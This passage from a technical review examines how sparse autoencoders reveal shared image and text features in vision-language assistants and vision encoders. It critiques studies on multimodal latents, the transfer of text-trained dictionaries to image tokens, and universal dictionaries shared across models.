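Rajaram and colleagues used human raters to compare latents with neurons. For each unit in a random sample of both, a rater saw pictures and text from across its range of activation and described the pictures and the text separately. The unit counted as multimodal if the two descriptions matched. The share of multimodal units rose from layer 8 to layer 24 for both latents and neurons, which suggests that the trend comes from the model and not from the sparse autoencoder. The latents were only slightly easier to interpret than the neurons.

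The sample contained about 25 latents per layer. If half of them were multimodal, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points either way, so the general trend is more reliable than the figure for any one layer. Sharing was highest in the layers where the image tokens had the least effect on the output. In the earlier layers, where steering works, Rajaram and colleagues could not steer the image tokens with vectors built from the names of ImageNet classes, which did no better than random ones. Vectors built from pictures of the classes worked well. So in the layers where image tokens still affect the output, the model seems to represent images in directions largely separate from those it uses for text.

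Their work on ImageNet classes also shows that a concept does not always correspond to a single latent. It takes about 20 latents to reproduce the difference between two classes' average image tokens well enough for steering. These latents still make sense individually, since those with positive weights respond to pictures of one class and those with negative weights to pictures of the other.

Liao and colleagues did not find the same rise in Qwen2.5-VL. They collected the ten pictures and ten captions that best represented each latent. One model described the active patches of each picture, and a second model described the highlighted words, summarized each set and scored how well the two summaries agreed. The table lists the plain dictionary first and the one trained with image regions second. The last column is the product of the other two and gives the share of all described latents whose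 two summaries agree.

| Layer | Summaries for both images and text | Share of these that agree | Agreeing share of all described latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% → 72% | 29% → 34% | 23% → 24% |
| 10 | 77% → 48% | 33% → 37% | 25% → 18% |
| 15 | 68% → 40% | 32% → 35% | 22% → 14% |
| 20 | 66% → 55% | 31% → 32% | 20% → 18% |

In the plain dictionary, the agreeing share stays between 20% and 25% at every layer. The two studies differ in the assistant, the dictionary's sparsity and the type of rater (human or automatic), and any of these could explain the disagreement. The rise in sharing with depth found in LLaVA-NeXT may therefore not hold for other assistants.

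The table also only partly supports Liao and colleagues' conclusion that their method improves consistency between images and text. Among latents with both an image and a text summary, agreement rises at every layer. But the method leaves far fewer latents with both, so the share of all latents that agree falls at three of the four layers. At layer 15, the share of latents with only an image summary rose from 27% to 58%. Training on image regions seems to produce more purely visual latents and somewhat better agreement among those that have both summaries.

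They also report that latents are much less coherent for images than for text. At layer 15, latents with both summaries had a MonoSemanticity score of 0.492 for images and 0.869 for text, and their method raised these to 0.518 and 0.881. They conclude that coherent visual concepts are harder for a dictionary to learn. That may be true, but the two scores are not on a common scale. Both come from SigLIP2 embeddings, where the baseline may differ between pictures and text. Texts can also repeat the same words, which makes them more similar than pictures of one concept ever are. In one of their examples, a latent's ten strongest texts all highlight a form of "socialize". Scoring random sets of ten pictures and ten texts would show how much of the difference remains after accounting for the baselines.

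### Counting shared latents in LLaVA

Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, extended the analysis of Zhang and colleagues' dictionary to text. For each of the first 5,000 latents, they took the five pictures and the five question–answer texts with the highest average activation, and again had LLaVA-72B describe each set. If a latent received a description for both sets, they measured how similar the two descriptions were using the text encoders of CLIP and ALIGN, a similar model. They counted the latent as multimodal if both similarity scores were above 0.8.

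By this test, 2,291 latents were textual, 470 visual and only 132 multimodal. The other 2,107 received no usable description. The multimodal count depends heavily on the similarity cut-off. Of the 249 latents with two descriptions, 223 passed at 0.7 and 23 at 0.9. Comparing descriptions of unrelated latents would show how much similarity arises by chance and give a basis for choosing the cut-off.

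The labels also hide some mixed latents. When a latent's two descriptions disagree, as they do for 117 of the 249, the method assigns it to whichever modality's description fits its examples better. A latent for parrots in pictures and kitchens in text would therefore count as either visual or textual. The labels also depend on the choice of examples. With the same dictionary, the method found 19 multimodal latents among the first 1,000 when it used LLaVA-NeXT's data and 9 when it used questions about COCO pictures.

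### Evidence that does not need descriptions

Lou and colleagues avoid descriptions by comparing the activations themselves. For each latent, they find the $K$ text tokens and $K$ image tokens that activate it most strongly. If $t_i$ and $v_i$ are the activation vectors of the $i$-th strongest in each list, the latent's cross-modal weight is

$$\omega_s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \cos(t_i, v_i) .$$

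A high weight is meant to show that the latent captures something common to images and text. But selecting vectors that activate the same latent already makes them similar. If a text token and an image token each have a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the latent's direction and are otherwise unrelated, they still have a similarity of 0.25 to each other. Any component that all tokens in a layer share would raise the weight further. The weight would need to be compared with random pairs of tokens before it could count as evidence of shared meaning.

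Lou and colleagues mainly use the weights to choose training data. They scored each example by summing the weights of its active latents, and kept the highest-scoring examples from a set of 40,000 rated answers to questions about pictures. LLaVA-NeXT trained on the top 20% scored 104.2 on a test of visual conversation, about 8% more than when trained on the full set. Across the models they trained, the average weight had a correlation of 0.84 with performance.

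The filter works, but probably not by detecting shared meaning. The best result, 108.2 with half the data, came from a simpler filter that counts the latents active on at least one text token and one image token, regardless of whether those tokens have anything in common. Even counting all active latents generally did better than choosing examples at random. All three scores tend to be higher for examples with many active latents, so part of the benefit may come from choosing richer pictures and longer answers.

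Olson and colleagues compared latents for pictures and words more directly, in an exploratory test on LLaVA-1.5 from August 2025. They asked the model to define a class, with a question such as "What is a clock?", and recorded which latents were most active. Then they asked it to describe a picture of the class without naming the class, and recorded the latents again. For nearly all the ImageNet classes they examined, the top 1% of latents for the two prompts overlapped substantially.

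The experiment's design makes this overlap much less surprising. Olson and colleagues trained the dictionary on middle-layer activations recorded while LLaVA was captioning ImageNet pictures, so it had specialized in descriptions of the same classes used in the test. More importantly, they read the latents for the picture from the assistant's written response, not from the image tokens, so they were comparing two texts about the same object. A definition of a clock and a description of one are both likely to mention hands, numbers and time.

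The test shows that a picture of an object can activate latents that are also active when the assistant defines the object, as should happen in any assistant that describes pictures correctly. Some of the overlap may not concern the object, since a latent for descriptive prose would be active in both cases. Comparing the definition of a clock with the description of a dog would measure how much of the overlap is unrelated to the object. Olson and colleagues present the result as qualitative and in need of further validation.

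### Is there more sharing than in CLIP?

Figures for CLIP and assistants are not directly comparable, because the studies used different tests for whether a latent responds to both images and text. In Kaushik and colleagues' TopK dictionary for CLIP, about 65% of latents were active on at least one picture and one caption. In Liao and colleagues' plain dictionaries for assistants, 66% to 77% of the described latents had summaries for both images and text, which required a recognizable theme in each set of examples. When the two themes also had to agree, the share in Qwen2.5-VL fell to between 20% and 25%. In LLaVA-NeXT, the share was 2.6% under Lanza and colleagues' stricter pipeline.

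Kaushik and colleagues' test would not help with an assistant, because almost any latent that responds to text would pass. A latent can become active on any of a picture's 576 image tokens. With 256 active latents per token, a picture produces 147,456 activations. Zhang and colleagues' dictionary has 131,072 latents, so the average latent is active more than once per picture.

Papadimitriou and colleagues' modality score would be more informative, but none of these studies of assistants reports it or the multimodal monosemanticity score. They therefore have no result comparable to Papadimitriou and colleagues' finding that nearly all activation in CLIP falls on single-modality latents. The available evidence does not show whether assistants share more or less across modalities than CLIP does. A low count like Lanza and colleagues' does not establish that they share less, because it may reflect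 a strict method of description.

A direct comparison between CLIP and a vision-language assistant could use the same COCO pictures and captions for both. In the assistant, researchers would average each latent's activation separately over a picture's tokens and its caption's tokens, giving one value for the picture and one for the caption, as in CLIP. They would also have to run the captions without the pictures, because the assistant's word tokens could otherwise carry image information, which CLIP's text encoder never receives.

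### Can written descriptions establish shared meaning?

Most of the counts above depend on a model's summary of a few strong examples, which can be wrong in both directions. Liao and colleagues describe a latent whose text examples all mention Big Ben. Their pipeline summarized its pictures as a tall, ornate clock tower with a pointed spire, and a judge that compared only the words might miss that this is the same building. A simpler pipeline, in which one model summarized all the pictures at once, found nothing in common. Across layer 5, the simpler pipeline found a theme for 66.4% of latents and the full one for 98.8%. Both pipelines described the same dictionary, so much of what looks like a property of the latents comes from the method of describing them.

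The errors can also make a latent's picture and text labels agree when they shouldn't. Lanza and colleagues gave the describing model the question and answer with each picture, and the picture with each text, because extra context improves its descriptions. CLIP ranked a description as the best match for its own pictures in 45% of cases, compared with 15% for Zhang and colleagues' descriptions, although Lanza and colleagues probably had fewer competing descriptions to rank. But a model given a kayaking question with a picture of a river may answer "kayaking" even if the active patches show only water. If the text label is also "kayaking", the latent would count as multimodal. Lanza and colleagues told the model to concentrate on the highlighted parts, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

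Liao and colleagues generated descriptions for pictures and text separately, which makes their evidence on this point better. However, their standard of agreement is lenient. The judge scored agreement from 0 to 1, and anything above 0 counted as a match. The judge's instructions assign 0.5 to a pair such as "chihuahua" and "malamute", so a latent for one breed in pictures and another in text would pass. Even so, about two thirds of the latents with summaries for both pictures and text failed. Some of these seem to have unrelated meanings. One responds to pugs in pictures and to the word "umpire" in text, and another to city skylines in pictures and to descriptions of Pomeranian dogs in text.

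An accurate description of what activates a latent can still miss its effect on the model's output. Zhang and colleagues found a latent that responded to the word "Barcelona" on street signs. LLaVA had wrongly said that a map showed Bolivia, but when they set this latent to a high value, the model answered from the map instead and didn't mention Barcelona. They suggest that the latent shifts the model's attention towards text in the image. Another latent, which responded to pictures of eating and to the written word "hungry", turned a story about Alice and Bob into one about greed, although the prompt contained no picture. This is better evidence than two matching labels that a latent has a shared meaning in images and text, but it is a selected example. When they set 100 object latents high while LLaVA was given a blank white picture, only 11 changed its description.

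Descriptions are stronger evidence when they are tested on predictions. Lanza and colleagues did this within text by having a language model use a description to judge which sentences activated the latent, and it scored 0.78. The same procedure could test whether a latent has the same meaning in text and pictures if a description based only on text were used to predict which new pictures activate the latent. The pictures should include near misses, such as canoes and empty rivers for a latent described as "kayaking", and descriptions of other latents would serve as the baseline. A description that passed would show that the latent's meaning in text carries over to pictures, without anyone having to decide whether two short phrases mean the same thing.

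## Applying text-trained sparse autoencoders to image tokens

A language model trained only on text can answer questions about images once researchers attach an image encoder and a connector. The connector may translate images into features the language model already uses for words. A sparse autoencoder trained only on text can test this. If image tokens consist of the same features as word tokens, the autoencoder should reconstruct them without further training, and the existing descriptions of its latents should match the images.

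In an early example noted by Rajaram and colleagues, text-trained dictionaries for Anthropic's model Claude contained a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge that also responded to pictures of it. This shows that some concepts transfer from text to images, but not how much of an image token the dictionary can explain.

### Three tests of transfer

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, turned the idea into three tests, which they ran at every layer of a language model. The first is reconstruction error. If $v_i$ is one of a picture's $N$ image tokens and $\hat v_i$ is its reconstruction, the error is

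$$E = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert v_i - \hat v_i \rVert_2^2 .$$

The second is the fraction of latents that are active, or L0 divided by the number of latents in the dictionary. A value of 0.0042 in a dictionary of 16,384 latents means about 69 active latents per token. The third is the match rate, the share of pictures for which GPT-4o judges that at least one of three lat descriptions strongly matches something the picture shows. The descriptions are those of the three latents most active anywhere in the picture.

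Reconstruction error, the number of active latents, and the fit between the latents' descriptions and the picture need to be checked together. If thousands of latents are active, the error can be low simply because a combination of so many directions can approximate almost any vector. Lou and colleagues' text-trained dictionary for Chameleon was dense in this way. If few latents are active but the error is high, the dictionary has missed most of the token's content. If both numbers are good but the descriptions don't fit the picture, the latents may represent something different on image tokens than on text.

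### A frozen language model with a linear connector

Venhoff's group built an assistant for this purpose. They connected CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder to Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google language model, with a single matrix. They trained only that matrix, first on 595,000 captioned images and then on 665,000 instruction examples. Each image became 256 tokens. The sparse autoencoders came from Gemma Scope, a public collection that covers every layer of Gemma 2.

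They measured error and sparsity on 5,000 examples and the match rate on 1,000. To see what values these three measures take on ordinary text with similar content, they also made a text-only version of each example, replacing the picture with the written answer to the question.

In the early layers, image tokens had higher reconstruction error and more active latents than text tokens, and the latents' descriptions rarely matched the picture. All three measures converged around layer 18 of 26. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that image tokens are fully mapped onto the language model's features by that layer but misaligned with them earlier.

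The assistant works, but not as well as the ones people use. It answered 72.6% of questions correctly on POPE, which asks whether an object is present in a picture, above the first LLaVA's 69.2%. On GQA, which asks about the contents of a scene, it scored 39.6%, below LLaVA-1.5's 62.0%.

### Why the language model had to stay frozen

LLaVA's training updated the language model as well as the connector. If a text-trained sparse autoencoder fails on image tokens in such a model, the tokens might not be represented with the language model's features, or those features might have changed after the autoencoder was trained. Freezing the language model rules out the second explanation.

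Gemma Scope's dictionaries come from the base version of Gemma 2, but the assistant uses the instruction-tuned version. This small remaining mismatch also affects the text-only examples, so they largely control for it.

Venhoff and colleagues also argue that freezing the language model forces the connector to translate images into features the model already has. This is less certain, because training rewards the connector only for correct answers, and some vectors might produce correct answers without resembling anything the model computes from text.

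### What the logit lens can and cannot show

The usual alternative to a dictionary is the logit lens. It multiplies a token's vector by the matrix the language model uses at its last layer to score possible next words, and lists the words with the highest scores. Neo and colleagues used this kind of decoding to find that LLaVA's image tokens move towards related words as they pass through the layers.

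The logit lens works only on vectors that are already in the form the last layer uses. If it returns nonsense in an early layer, the token may contain nothing related to language, or it may contain a language feature that the model has not yet converted into a prediction. Gemma Scope has a separate dictionary for each layer, so it can in principle be used to detect features in early layers too.

Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) show in *LatentLens* how much the logit lens misses. They compared image tokens with the vectors of words in context, which they collected by running about 3 million short descriptions of image regions through the same language model. They tested nine combinations of a frozen image encoder and a frozen language model. GPT-5 then judged whether any of the five closest words related to the patch or to the rest of the image.

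With the logit lens, fewer than 25% of image tokens in the early layers were interpretable by this standard. When tokens were compared with words in context, 60% to 85% were interpretable in almost every layer and model. For one patch showing the written word "couch", the closest word in context was "couch", while the logit lens gave "potato", a plausible next word.

Krojer and colleagues also found that image tokens in the first layers were closest to text vectors from the middle layers, often layers 8 to 16. This suggests another explanation for the late convergence in Gemma. The layer 1 dictionary was trained only on text at layer 1, so an image token that already resembles text at layer 8 would do badly on all three tests, even though it consists of the language model's features. The late convergence might then partly reflect text tokens reaching a form that the image tokens had from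 the start. Applying the middle-layer dictionaries to image tokens from the first layers would test this.

However, a close neighbour is weaker evidence than a good reconstruction that the language model's features capture an image token. If the closest word has a cosine similarity of 0.4 to the token, that word's direction accounts for only 16% of the token's squared length. Most of the token could lie outside the language model's features even if its nearest words describe the patch well.

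### Long vectors raise the error and activate more latents

The reconstruction error also depends on the length of the vectors. If a dictionary misses 20% of the squared length of every token, a text token of length 10 has an error of 20 and an image token of length 50 has an error of 500. The image token appears to fit 25 times worse, even though the dictionary fits both equally well.

Longer token vectors can also activate more latents. Gemma Scope's dictionaries use JumpReLU, so a latent is active only if its score passes a learned threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 and three latents score 2.0, 0.5 and 0.3 on a token. Only the first is active. If another token's vector points the same way but is five times as long, the scores are 10, 2.5 and 1.5, and all three latents are active. The two extra latents represent interference and distort the reconstruction.

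Image tokens have longer vectors than text tokens in many assistants. *Implicit Multimodal Alignment* (2024) found that both have very long vectors, with images the longer of the two, and that the lengths grow during training. *The Unseen Bias* (2025) measured vector lengths before and after the connector and found that some connectors reduced the difference between images and text, but a substantial difference remained in every model it analysed.

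The difference in length could also explain why image tokens seem to align only gradually. In these language models, each step takes a copy of the token rescaled to a standard length and adds its output to the original. The output is about the same size whatever the token's length, so it changes a long token's direction less. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) tested this by shrinking image tokens to a hundredth of their size at the input. The early layers then transformed them much as they transform text, but the model's image understanding got worse. A fair control should therefore leave the model's tokens unchanged and rescale only the copy that goes to the dictionary.

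Venhoff and colleagues do not report vector lengths or an error adjusted for length, so it is unclear how much of the early misalignment is due to differences in length. The comparison with text does not settle this, because the text tokens may have shorter vectors.

A good reconstruction can also be misleading. Suppose every image token is the sum of a common part of length 10 and a perpendicular part of length 1 that depends on the picture. A dictionary that reconstructs only the common part, using the same few latents each time, has an error of only about 1% of the squared length, but its code contains no information about the picture.

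The fraction of variance unexplained, $1 - R^2$, corrects for both problems, because length cancels out and reconstructing only the common part explains none of the variance. In the last example, the fraction would be 100%.

### How often would a description match by chance?

The match rate counts a success if any one of three descriptions fits. If a typical description fits a randomly chosen picture with probability $p$, and the three are independent, the chance of a match is

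$$1 - (1-p)^3 .$$

This is 27% for $p = 0.1$ and 49% for $p = 0.2$. Descriptions such as "people" or "buildings" fit many photographs, so a chance rate this high is plausible.

Venhoff and colleagues reduce the problem by leaving out latents that are active on more than 5% of their pictures or on more than 0.5% of the text behind the descriptions, which removes many latents for very common things. But they have no baseline from mismatched pictures. They could get one by giving the judge the three descriptions from one picture together with a different picture, and counting how often it still reports a match. Their text-only examples don't provide this baseline, because they show how high the match rate can go when the content is in words.

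Chance could explain why matches increase with depth only if the chance rate also rises with depth, which it may. If the early dictionaries have many latents for word fragments and grammar, the descriptions of those latents would seldom fit any picture. Later dictionaries may have more latents for topics and objects, whose descriptions would fit pictures more often, including the wrong ones. The chance rate would therefore have to be measured separately at each layer.

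The judge can also be wrong. Krojer and colleagues checked theirs against 1,020 human annotations and found agreement of 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Results from their other two methods give some idea of how readily the same judge accepts words. It accepted an average of 24% of tokens with the logit lens and 32% with words from the model's input vocabulary, compared with 68% with words in context. But the words in context came from image descriptions, so even wrongly assigned ones would fit pictures more often than random vocabulary would.

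### Late alignment in Gemma and none in LLaMA

Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, repeated the three tests with more models. They combined three language models (Gemma-2-2B-it, Gemma-2-9B-it and LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct) with three image encoders (CLIP, DINOv2 and I-JEPA). I-JEPA learns by predicting the representations of hidden parts of an image. They kept the encoders and language models frozen and trained only a linear connector.

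In both Gemma models, image tokens again started with a high error and many active latents, and approached the values for text only in the final layers. In LLaMA, the error and the number of active latents stayed high throughout the network, and the match rate was low at every layer. The frozen LLaMA model still answered questions about pictures, which counts against the argument that freezing the language model forces a connector to use existing features.

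However, the LLaMA assistant was weak. It scored about 41% on GQA with CLIP, slightly less than the much smaller Gemma-2-2B assistant, while Gemma-2-9B reached almost 50%. The LLaMA assistant's connector may have been poorly trained, in which case better assistants built on LLaMA might still align. Krojer and colleagues found most image tokens interpretable at every layer of a frozen LLaMA3-8B, but they used a more elaborate connector, and their test can find tokens interpretable even when a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct them.

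### Training the connector to fit the dictionary

Kravets and colleagues then made alignment part of the connector's training. Their method, VISTA, adds the dictionary's reconstruction error on image tokens in the first five layers to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{l=0}^{4} E_l .$$

The dictionary and the language model stay fixed, so only the connector can lower the error.

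With this change, image tokens matched text in error and sparsity from the first layer, in both LLaMA and Gemma. For DINOv2 with Gemma-2-2B, the match rate roughly tripled. It was 63% on ordinary photographs and 58% on 500 sketches, paintings and other images unlike the training data. If the three descriptions are independent, each needs to fit only about 28% of the time to produce a 63% match rate. The paper describes neither a baseline from mismatched pictures nor a filter for common latents, so it is unclear how far 63% is above chance.

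The effect of the added loss on performance depended on the language model. The table gives GQA accuracy in per cent, first without the loss and then with it.

| Language model | CLIP | DINOv2 | I-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-it | 43.0 → 41.0 | 43.5 → 42.1 | 40.5 → 39.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 49.6 → 44.2 | 47.4 → 47.3 | 44.9 → 42.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.3 → 44.5 | 41.0 → 51.6 | 39.6 → 44.5 |

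The drops in performance with Gemma suggest that the constraint removes some visual detail that text features cannot express. On POPE, the assistant built with CLIP and Gemma-2-2B recognised 62.4% of the objects present, down from 74.5%. The gains with LLaMA suggest that the added loss term helped train a connector that had not learned well without it.

A latent's description can also match the picture when the latent is most active outside the object it describes. Kravets and colleagues selected latents whose descriptions named an object in the picture and checked whether each latent was most active on an image token inside that object's bounding box. With Gemma-2-2B as the language model, this was true in 93% of cases for DINOv2, 70% for I-JEPA and only 20% for CLIP. If the boxes cover about a fifth of the picture on average, a randomly chosen token would also fall inside the box 20% of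 the time. Venhoff and colleagues used CLIP with the same language model, so many of their matches may also have come from tokens outside the object.

### Does forced alignment reveal features or impose them?

Training with the added loss produces a different assistant, so the dictionary can describe that assistant's image tokens well but may describe those of an assistant with an ordinary connector poorly. This is clearest for LLaMA, whose image tokens fit the text features only when it was trained with the added loss. The experiment therefore shows that text features can carry enough visual information to answer questions, but not that ordinary assistants use them for this.

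The added loss trained the connector to reduce reconstruction error, but it did not directly train it to activate latents whose descriptions matched the picture. The loss could have been low even if the connector had represented dogs with the latents for tax law. The descriptions of the active latents still tended to match the picture, which suggests that the language model processes these features in much the same way whether they come from words or images.

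Changing the latents gave more direct evidence. In 100 photographs, the researchers edited the image tokens covering an object, either subtracting the decoder direction for that object or adding the direction for another. A judge scored the model's description 0 if it did not change as intended, 1 if it did but also gained invented details, and 2 if it changed as intended without invented details. With DINOv2 and Gemma-2-2B, the average score was 1.43 for removing an object and 1.46 for replacing one, compared with 0.22 and 0.06 with an ordinary connector. With LLaMA, the scores were 1.29 and 1.56, compared with 0.00 and 0.02 with an ordinary connector.

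Vector length also complicates this comparison. The researchers multiplied every direction by 10 with every connector. The added loss is not adjusted for length, so a connector can lower it by producing shorter image tokens. A change of fixed size has more effect on a shorter token, which might account for some of the improvement. Making the change a fixed percentage of each token's length would remove this difference.

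With CLIP and Gemma-2-2B, the added loss lowered the scores from 0.46 and 0.38 to 0.40 and 0.18. Kravets and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's poor localization, which matters because they changed only the tokens over the object. Their best result beat earlier methods that change latents in the image encoder, which scored at most 1.06 for removal and 0.99 for replacement. But those methods used CLIP, so much of the advantage may come from DINOv2.

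### A sparse code trained on images and text together

*SAVERA* (Shen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains a new sparse encoder instead of starting from a text-trained dictionary. The encoder has 16,384 latents and sits between a frozen DINOv2 and the frozen language model Vicuna-7B. It encodes the original image features, a version of them adapted for the language model, and text vectors from layer 16 of Vicuna. Two additional losses make the adapted image code similar to its caption's code, and make each latent vary across images as it does across their captions.

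The result is weak evidence of which features Vicuna already had, because training created the shared latents and rewarded their agreement. It does show that a shared code can be useful. On COCO captions, SAVERA scored 0.562 on CIDEr, a measure of overlap with human captions, compared with 0.511 for the best of the connectors trained on the same data. SAVERA still scored 0.538 without the shared encoder, so much of its advantage came from other parts of the system.

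Shen and colleagues also found that classifiers were less accurate on image features adapted to language than on the original features. Accuracy fell from 76.1% to 65.5% for spatial relations and from 66.6% to 59.8% for object recognition. Their system therefore also gives the language model information from the original features, and without it the CIDEr score fell to 0.501. Such a loss of detail would also fit Gemma's lower scores under VISTA.

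### Assistants with a fine-tuned language model

Most assistants in use have a language model that was adapted to images through further training. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) ran an early test on one such model, PaliGemma 2. It fed the model's activations into a text-trained sparse autoencoder for Gemma and used the resulting latents to classify photographs of objects, food and flowers. The paper calls the results promising but preliminary. Successful classification would show that the latents retain information about the picture, but not that they keep the meanings they had on text, since even random directions can preserve enough information to separate classes.

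In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) adjust for vector length, which the frozen-model studies do not. They took text-trained dictionaries for LLaMA-3.1-8B and trained them further on activations from LLaVA-MORE, an assistant built on a fine-tuned version of that model. Every dictionary used 50 active latents per token, so none could improve its fit by activating more. After further training on image tokens alone, the dictionaries left 3.7% of the variance unexplained on average across layers, compared with 0.5% after further training on text tokens alone.

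Image tokens were harder to reconstruct even with a measure that corrects for length. But this did not test purely text-trained dictionaries, because the dictionaries had been adapted to the assistant. The more relevant result is that training on image tokens changed the dictionaries' directions greatly in the early layers and much less in the later ones, which suggests that image tokens in later layers are closer to the original text features. Naghashyar and colleagues therefore found signs of alignment in the later layers of the language model, whereas Kravets and colleagues found none. Fine-tuning may explain the difference. However, a direction also stays the same if no image token activates its latent, so the comparison should include only latents that are active on images.

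Tests that don't use sparse autoencoders have had mixed results on fine-tuned assistants. Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, located objects by comparing the text of a class name with the vectors that attention retrieves from image tokens. In three assistants, performance on this and related segmentation tasks improved over roughly the first two thirds of the layers and then fell steeply. By contrast, Krojer and colleagues found that, on average across layers, 55% to 62% of image tokens were interpretable in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, but only 33% to 35% in two larger assistants.

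Late alignment may make assistants worse at recalling facts about pictures. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) studied five assistants on tasks that require recognising something in a picture and then recalling a fact about it. Some recognised the subject only after the layers that normally retrieve facts, and they recalled facts much less well than their language models did from text. Others recognised it early enough to use those layers. The depth at which the language model can use a picture therefore differs between assistants, and the figure of layer 18 of 26 comes from only one of them.

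Newer dictionaries allow the three tests to be run on more recent models. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes Gemma Scope 2, which covers the Gemma 3 family from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and the larger of these models accept images. It would be useful to compare these dictionaries with ones trained on image tokens, like those that *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) trained for Gemma 4. If a text-trained dictionary of the same size and sparsity reconstructed image tokens almost as well, most of its error would come from the limit on active latents and not from a lack of suitable features.

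## One dictionary shared by several models

Two sparse autoencoders trained on different encoders number their latents independently, so latent 12 in one has nothing to do with latent 12 in the other. The activations can't be compared directly either, because the encoders use vectors of different widths and scales, and their coordinates have no common meaning. A shared dictionary gives each model its own encoder and decoder but makes them all use the same list of latents. If $v^{(i)}$ is model $i$'s activation for an image patch, then

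$$z^{(i)} = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{(i)}(v^{(i)} - b^{(i)})\big), \qquad \hat v^{(i \to j)} = W_{\text{dec}}^{(j)}\, z^{(i)} .$$

The second formula rebuilds model $j$'s activation from model $i$'s code. Each latent has a separate decoder direction in each model, and the models share only its index, so training has to make that index represent the same concept in every model.

### One training step of Universal SAE

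In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary of this kind on the final layers of three image encoders: DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer (ViT) trained to classify ImageNet pictures. The dictionary has 6,144 latents and uses TopK. To compare the same patches across models, they dropped the CLS tokens, which SigLIP lacks, and resampled DINOv2's image tokens to the grid of the other two. They also standardized each model's activations so that the model with the largest activations would not dominate the loss.

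Each training step picks one model at random, for example DINOv2. DINOv2's encoder turns a batch of its activations into codes, and all three decoders then use these codes to rebuild their own models' activations for the same patches. The loss adds up the three errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j} \big\lVert v^{(j)} - W_{\text{dec}}^{(j)}\, z^{(i)} \big\rVert .$$

The step updates only DINOv2's encoder and decoder. So if a patch shows a parrot, DINOv2's encoder can lower SigLIP's part of the error only by activating latents that SigLIP's decoder already uses for parrots. Over many steps, this pushes the three encoders towards a common code.

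The shared dictionary reconstructed activations somewhat less accurately than dictionaries trained on one model. Its R² on ImageNet was 0.77 for DINOv2, 0.61 for SigLIP and 0.59 for the ViT, compared with about 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7 for the single-model dictionaries. Reconstruction was less accurate when the code came from a different model, but R² was positive for every pair.

### How often latents are active in all three models

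Thasarathan and colleagues first counted how evenly each latent's activations divide between the models. If $p_i$ is model $i$'s share of them and $M$ the number of models, the firing entropy is

$$\text{FE} = -\frac{1}{\log M}\sum_i p_i \log p_i ,$$

which is 1 for an even division and 0 if only one model activates the latent. More than 1,000 latents were at or near 1. A second group clustered around 0.6, which is about what a latent gets if two models activate it equally and the third never does ($\log 2/\log 3 = 0.63$). Very few latents scored below 0.2.

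The division can be even when the models activate the latent on different patches. The co-firing proportion is a stricter measure of agreement. It is the share of a latent's activations in one model that occur on patches where the latent is active in all three. It was 27% for DINOv2, 33% for the ViT and 34% for SigLIP, and above 50% for roughly the first hundred latents. If a latent were active on 1% of patches in each model independently, the proportion would be 0.01%, so the agreement is far above chance.

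The researchers also conclude that the most universal latents are the most important. They measure importance as energy, the squared length of a latent's average contribution to the reconstruction. The correlation between energy and the number of co-firings was 0.63 overall and 0.89 among latents with more than 1,000 co-firings. Part of this correlation comes from how often latents are active. If a latent becomes active twice as often in every model and the models agree as well as before, its co-firings double and its energy quadruples. Correlating energy with the co-firing proportion instead of the count would be a better test.

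Even a latent that is active in all three models can differ in meaning between them. Thasarathan and colleagues generated images that maximize the same latent in each model. DINOv2's images showed curves and other simple patterns at a much larger scale than the other models' images. For a latent that responds to brown grass, some models' images also contained birds.

### Matches with single-model dictionaries, and latents peculiar to DINOv2

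If the shared latents reflect the encoders and not just the joint training, many should also appear in dictionaries trained on one encoder. Thasarathan and colleagues paired decoder directions one to one and counted a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match. They found matches for 38% of the shared latents in the ViT's dictionary, 26% in DINOv2's and 23% in SigLIP's, and none for random directions. Among the 1,000 latents that co-fired most often, the average similarity was 0.52 for the ViT, 0.65 for DINOv2 and 0.40 for SigLIP.

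They take the many unmatched latents as a sign that universal training discovers concepts that separate training misses. But a new random seed alone changes many latents, as *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* shows, so we can't conclude this without knowing how often two ordinary DINOv2 dictionaries of this size match. If they matched on only 30% of latents, the observed 26% would mean that joint training had changed almost nothing, whereas if they matched on 80%, it would mean that joint training had replaced most of the latents.

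Latents with low firing entropy point to differences between the encoders. Several latents active only in DINOv2 respond to geometry, such as lines converging on a vanishing point, scenes tilted to the left or right, surfaces sloping uphill, the top faces of boxes and the brims of domes. The researchers attribute these to DINOv2's training, which rewards consistent vectors for different crops of the same image. This explanation is plausible, but a latent that is inactive in SigLIP shows only that SigLIP's encoder doesn't use that latent. SigLIP could still represent perspective with a combination of other latents. A classifier trained to detect converging lines from SigLIP's activations would show whether the information is missing.

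Crosscoders, which are used on language models, also give two models a common code. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) reports that crosscoders with an L1 penalty often label latents as exclusive to one model when they are not. In the worst case, which involved a model fine-tuned for reasoning, 98.3% of these labels were wrong. Universal SAE uses TopK, which may avoid the problem, but nobody has checked its DINOv2 latents for such errors.

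### SPARC chooses the same latents for every model

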